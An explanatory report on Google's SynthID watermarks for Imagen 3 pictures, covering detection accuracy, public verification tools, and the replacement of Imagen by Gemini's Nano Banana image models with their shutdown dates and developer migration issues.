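People often resize, crop or compress pictures before sharing them, so a useful watermark has to survive these changes. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of edit. It set the detector to wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest versions of the edits. The detector found 99.98% of the marks when edit strength varied at random and 99.72% under the harshest edits. The best rival method found 83.37% under the harshest edits.

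These results are impressive, but Google ran the test itself, using ordinary photographs and the partner version of SynthID. They therefore give only a rough idea of how well the watermarks on Imagen 3's images survive.

Deliberate attempts to remove a watermark, or to forge one on a real photograph, are harder to defend against. Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security was impossible, and that they had tried to make important attacks as difficult and resource-intensive as they could. A watermark is therefore strong evidence of a picture's origin, but not proof.

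### How far to trust a positive result

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a detector checks a large number of images. Suppose a detector checks a million images, of which 10,000 are watermarked. If it finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 990,000, it will flag 9,500 images correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 91% of its flags will be correct.

The general formula for this share is:

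$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of images with a mark, $t$ is the share of marked images that the detector finds, and $f$ is the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags. The table gives this example and three variations. All four are illustrative and assume a million images and a detector that finds 95% of marked images.

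| Images with a mark | Unmarked images wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99.0% |

When watermarks are very rare, as in the second row, more than half of the alarms are false. Finding more of the watermarks hardly helps. In the first row, even a detector that found 99.98% of them would be right in only 91.0% of its alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the last row shows.

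Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. That claim is fair for one picture that already looks suspicious, a case closer to the third row. It is less reliable for a website that scans every upload, a use that Gowal and colleagues expected to become common.

The watermark also doesn't show how much of a picture AI made. A marked picture may be a real photograph that someone used Google's AI to change only in part.

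### Who can check for a mark

Google added a check for SynthID marks to the Gemini app in November 2025, 13 months after it completed the Imagen 3 rollout. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload a picture and ask whether Google AI made it. Gemini then looks for the mark and also uses "its own reasoning" in its reply. That reasoning is not a watermark test, so users should check whether Gemini reports finding a mark.

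Google extended the checks to Search and Chrome in 2026 (Windows Report, *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*). According to Kitson's *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (2026), people were making more than a million checks a day across the three products by October.

A separate website, SynthID Detector, can also recognise marks from other companies. Kohli (2025) announced it in May 2025 in *SynthID Detector*, and Google first tested it with journalists, other media professionals and researchers. Google opened it to the public in October 2026. Kohli (2026) announced the opening on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, while Rijo (2026) dated it to 6 October in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

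| | Gemini app | SynthID Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Signed-in users with a personal account or a qualifying Workspace account | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Whose SynthID marks it reads | Google's | Google's, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Kakao's, with Apple's to follow |
| Languages | All those the Gemini app supports | English |
| Possible results | Mark found, not found or unclear | Mark found or not found |
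| Limits on use | About 10 images in 24 hours | Daily limits, and a ban on automated bulk checks |

The limits on use may also help protect the watermark. Gowal and colleagues listed limiting the number of queries as one way to defend a watermarking system against attack.

### What a missing mark does not prove

A picture without a SynthID mark may still come from AI, because many image models don't use SynthID, and those that do may have made pictures before adopting it. Rijo reported that, according to its website, SynthID Detector is "not a general AI detector".

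A picture may still have come from Google's AI even if no SynthID watermark is detected. On its help page for the Gemini app, Google says that if the app finds no mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, but further down it says that the app may fail to detect a mark after many alterations. The second statement is right and agrees with the advice on SynthID Detector's website.

How much a missing mark should change someone's mind depends on what they knew beforehand. Suppose that a picture has an even chance of carrying a mark, and that the detector performs as in the example above. If it finds nothing, the chance that the picture has a mark falls to about 5%:

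$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.048$$

This figure is also illustrative, because Google has not published accuracy rates for the public detector. It excludes images that Google chose not to watermark.

The Gemini app now also checks for Content Credentials, which record a file's origin and editing history. A company can attach them to a picture whether or not AI made it, and they can include details that a watermark does not. But Gowal and colleagues noted that software often strips them out by accident and that anyone can easily remove them, so their absence also proves little.

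## How Imagen 3 was replaced and shut down

The Gemini app switched from Imagen 3 to Imagen 4 on 20 May 2025, a little over seven months after Google completed the worldwide rollout. Developers could still use the main version of Imagen 3 through the Gemini API until Google shut it down on 10 November 2025. Google scheduled the last Imagen models to close on 17 August 2026. Their replacements, the Nano Banana models, are versions of Gemini that make and edit pictures directly.

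### When the Gemini app stopped using Imagen 3

Google was still extending access to Imagen 3 on 6 February 2025, when it released the improved December version, imagen-3.0-generate-002, through the Gemini API at $0.03 an image. Solovyev wrote that paying developers would get it first and that a free tier was "coming soon".

Google announced Imagen 4 at its I/O conference that May. TechRadar's *Gemini’s AI images have been updated to Imagen 4* (2025) reported the same day that the new model was replacing Imagen 3 and was available to all Gemini users. Android Authority's *Google's upgraded image generator finally spells things right* (2025) also dated its arrival in the Gemini apps to 20 May. Google's *5 things from I/O to try right now* listed Imagen 4 among the features already available worldwide, and its *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* described the model as built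 into the app.

None of these announcements gives a separate date for switching off Imagen 3 in the app. Google's October 2024 rollout had reached some accounts weeks before others, so a few people may have kept Imagen 3 for some days after 20 May, but there is no sign that Google offered the old and new models side by side. Developers could still call Imagen 3 for nearly six months after the app stopped using it, so the API shutdown date is a poor guide to which model ordinary users had.

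Google promoted Imagen 4 mainly for finer detail in textures such as fabric and animal fur, and for better spelling in pictures that contained words. TechRadar called it the first Imagen model to reach 2K resolution, about 2,000 pixels on the longer side. That could be true only of pictures at their original size, since Google could already enlarge Imagen 3's pictures to 2,048 pixels and beyond.

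Google released a preview of Imagen 4 to developers on 24 June 2025. Geekflare's *Imagen 4 Is Now in Gemini API* listed the price as $0.04 an image, a third more than Imagen 3, and $0.06 for Imagen 4 Ultra, which followed prompts more closely. Google released both for general use on 14 August, along with a faster version, Imagen 4 Fast. On 26 August, it released a preview of the first Nano Banana model.

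| Model | Developers first got it | Status by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (version 002) | 6 February 2025 | Shut down on 10 November 2025 |
| Imagen 4 | 24 June 2025 | Shutdown scheduled for 17 August 2026 |
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | 26 August 2025 | Due to close on Google Cloud on 15 March 2027 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 20 November 2025 | Available |
| Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) | 26 February 2026 | Google advised moving to 2.1, but set no end date |
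| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 30 June 2026 | Available |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 6 October 2026 | Available |

The dates come from Google's log of API changes for developers, except for the first Nano Banana's closing date. That date comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, where Google announced an extension from October 2026.

### From a separate image model to Gemini itself

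With Imagen 3, Gemini passed a written prompt to a separate image model. A Nano Banana model takes text and images as input and can return both, so it doesn't need a second model to generate the image.

The difference matters most when someone wants to change a picture they already have. When a user asked for a green dragon instead of a red one, Imagen 3 probably started again from a new prompt. The picture at turn $n$ then depended only on that prompt, $c_n$:

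$$x_n \sim p(x \mid c_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the picture, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the model produces one of the many pictures that could fit. With a Gemini image model, the earlier messages and pictures are also part of the input:

$$x_n \sim p(x \mid u_1, x_1, \ldots, u_{n-1}, x_{n-1}, u_n)$$

where $u_n$ is the user's message at turn $n$. The model can look at the red dragon while it draws the green one.

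A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the prompt leaves ten visible details open, such as the curve of the tail or the position of a tree, and that each has two equally likely versions. A model that starts again from the text alone keeps all ten with a probability of

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

or about 0.1%. A real picture has far more than ten such details, so the user would practically always get a different dragon. If a model that can see the old picture keeps each detail 99% of the time, all ten survive one edit with a probability of $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

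Errors still build up over a long conversation. With the same invented numbers, the probability of making five edits without an error is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. When Google released Nano Banana 2.1 in October 2026, it listed better "multi-turn character consistency" among the improvements, which suggests that characters had still been changing between edits.

Google could offer editing without retiring Imagen. PhoneArena's *Latest change to Gemini app by Google allows you to show others* describes an editor in the Gemini app that worked on people's own photographs as well as on generated pictures. Users could add or remove objects, change a background or combine photos. Google had also been selling an Imagen 3 editing model to businesses since December 2024. The Gemini image models added a single system for conversation, drawing and editing.

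Developers pay for a model's input as well as its output, so they pay to send the old picture back at every turn. Google measures both in tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. On 4 November 2025, it cut the charge for inputting a picture to the first Nano Banana from 1,290 tokens to 258 and said that this would make editing cheaper.

### What developers had to change

Developers had to change more than the model name in their code to switch from Imagen to a Gemini image model. Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile and web apps, published instructions for the switch. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* tells developers to replace the Imagen-specific commands with those used for any Gemini model and to specify that they want a picture in the reply. Their apps also have to handle replies without a picture.

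Some Imagen settings had no equivalent:

| Setting | Imagen | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the picture | Developer could choose | Developer can choose |
| Pictures per request | Developer could ask for several | Always one |
| File format | Developer could choose | Always PNG |
| SynthID watermark | Had a setting | Always added |
| Pictures of people | Had a setting | Allowed by default |

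The missing settings were mostly a minor inconvenience. A developer who wants four pictures can send the same request four times, and can convert a PNG file to another format. The watermark row may not describe a change for most people, because Solovyev had written that every picture Imagen 3 made through the Gemini API would carry a watermark.

Firebase recommends Nano Banana 2 as the replacement for both Imagen 4 Fast and the standard Imagen 4. It recommends the minimal level of "thinking", the reasoning a Gemini model does before it answers, for developers who used the fast model, and the high level for those who used the standard one. Developers can therefore trade speed for more thinking by changing a setting instead of switching models. In later instructions, Google replaced Nano Banana 2 with Nano Banana 2.1.

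### The shutdown dates

Google closed Imagen in stages, and it moved the later dates at least once.

| Product | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 in the Gemini app | None announced | Imagen 4 took over on 20 May 2025 |
| imagen-3.0-generate-002 in the Gemini API | 10 November 2025 | Google recorded the shutdown that day |
| Imagen 3 editing model on Google Cloud (imagen-3.0-capability-001) | 30 June 2026, then probably 17 August | End date unconfirmed |
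| Imagen 4 | 24 or 30 June 2026, then 17 August | Still working on 27 July; end date unconfirmed |

Google shut down Imagen 3 in November 2025, recorded the shutdown in its API log, and told developers to use Imagen 4 instead. Developers who did had to switch again about nine months later.

Google's services gave conflicting shutdown dates for 2026. In an earlier version of its instructions, Firebase said that all Imagen models would shut down on 24 June. Google Cloud gave 30 June for the standard Imagen 4 model and the Imagen 3 editing model. On 15 June, Google announced in its API log that the three Imagen 4 models would shut down on 17 August. In its revised instructions, Firebase said that every Imagen model across Google would shut down "as early as August 17, 2026". It also listed a replacement for the Imagen 3 editing model, so that model's deadline had probably moved too.

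The June dates did not take effect for Imagen 4. A developer wrote in *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, that a request to the fast version had succeeded on 27 July. The same request failed in a newly created project, and failed again on 3 August. Requests to the other Imagen models also failed in the new project. The developer suspected a fault in its permissions.

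A more likely explanation is Google Cloud's documented rule that blocks new access to a model one month before retirement but lets existing customers continue until the retirement date. For a retirement on 17 August, the block would begin on 17 July. An old project would still work on 27 July and a new one would not, which is what the developer saw. The evidence is weaker for the Imagen 3 editing model, because the developer reported only that it failed in the new project. It would have failed there whether it closed in June or was due to close in August.

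It is harder to establish whether Google kept to the 17 August date. Its API log up to 13 October 2026 has no entry for the shutdown, and neither do Google Cloud's release notes up to 21 October. These omissions are weak evidence that Google missed the date, because the API log also has no entry for the end of two Nano Banana previews that Google had planned to close on 25 June. Google Cloud had retired both previews from its own platform by 17 July, according to its release notes.

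The developer instructions do not confirm the August shutdown either. The Russian version, Firebase's *Как перейти с Imagen на модель Gemini Nano Banana*, recommends Nano Banana 2.1, so someone updated it after that model came out in October, but it still describes the shutdown as a future event. Most likely, Google closed the remaining models on 17 August or soon afterwards and did not revise that sentence. No source reports a further delay.

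### The complaint about masks

The Imagen 3 editing model could accept a mask, a second image that marks which part of a picture the model may change. Its suggested replacement apparently could not. With a mask, someone selling furniture could replace the sofa in a photograph without changing the rest of the room.

In its strictest form, editing with a mask follows a simple rule for each pixel $i$:

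$$y_i = m_i\,\hat{x}_i + (1-m_i)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value, $\hat{x}_i$ is the value the model generates, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. If a pixel's red value is 142 and the model generates 90, the final value is 90 inside the mask and 142 outside. A written instruction such as "change only the sofa" doesn't guarantee that the rest of the image stays the same, because the model may interpret it correctly and still alter the carpet slightly.

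On 23 March 2026, Google emailed customers that it would retire the editing model on 30 June and recommended the first Nano Banana instead. One developer objected on the same Google forum, in *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026). Their app relied on masks that users drew themselves, which the recommended model did not seem to accept, and Imagen 4 had no editing version. The developer also said that Google's public documentation still showed no retirement date for the editing model. A second developer planned to switch to a competing model, flux-fill, and complained that editing by text was less accurate.

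The thread contains no answer from Google. Firebase's instructions list Nano Banana 2, and later 2.1, as the replacement for the editing model, but the settings they list don't mention masks. Developers could enforce the rule above themselves by letting Nano Banana edit the whole picture and then pasting the original pixels back outside the mask. This protects the rest of the room but can leave a visible seam if the model has moved the sofa or changed the lighting.

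The complaint is stronger because Google had recently encouraged this use. In September 2025, Firebase (2025) recommended Imagen for specialised tasks "where image control is critical" and Nano Banana for conversational editing. Six months later, Google told customers to use Nano Banana for both.

In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a developer reported having clients who required their AI models to run in Canada. Imagen 4 seemed to be Google's only image model available there, so the developer feared having to remove image generation for those clients.

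### What free users can make in late 2026

Free users of the Gemini app can do much more with images than they could in October 2024. Google has since added some features for everyone and others for subscribers first.

| Feature | Free users, October 2024 | Free users, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from a written prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Pictures of people | No | Yes |
| Editing an uploaded photo | Not offered | Yes |
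| Pictures based on personal data | Not offered | Eligible users in the US |
| Making and editing video with Gemini Omni | Not offered | No, according to Google's May 2026 announcement |

The number of images a free user could make also rose, at least until 2025. TechRadar wrote in May 2025, without giving a source, that free users could expect about 10 to 20 a day with Imagen 3, depending on demand, and Gemini Advanced subscribers up to 100 to 150. The limits Google published later that year, when Imagen 3 was no longer in the app, were at least five times as high for both groups. Google's release notes from late September 2025 to July 2026 list no daily image limits, so the current limits may be different.

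Free users can also reach Nano Banana from more places. In January 2026, Google let people in the US edit images from a panel in its Chrome browser without a subscription, which it required only for a separate tool that automates web tasks. In May, it added image generation to Gemini Live, the app's voice conversation feature, on Android phones and iPhones worldwide.

The newest free feature is personalised images, which subscribers had had since April. Bonggolto (2026), in *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall*, reported on 29 June 2026 that Google was making it free to eligible US users over the following weeks. If a user asks for a picture of their dream living room, for instance, Gemini will use their interests and information from linked Google apps, such as Google Photos, to create it. It can also use the labels on their photos to identify people who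 are important to them.

That requires much more personal information than Imagen 3 needed. Google leaves the connections off by default and lets users choose which apps to link. It also told users that it does not directly train its models on their private photo libraries, though it does train them on prompts and Gemini's responses.

Video is the main creative feature that Google kept for subscribers. Gemini Omni, which combines text, photos and existing clips into new video, came to paying users aged 18 and over in May 2026. Google had not announced it for free accounts in its release notes by the end of July. Google's top plan, AI Ultra, now starts at $100 a month and allows more use of the video tools and Google's most capable models. Developers have to pay too. Firebase listed the original Nano Banana, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro as requiring a billing account.
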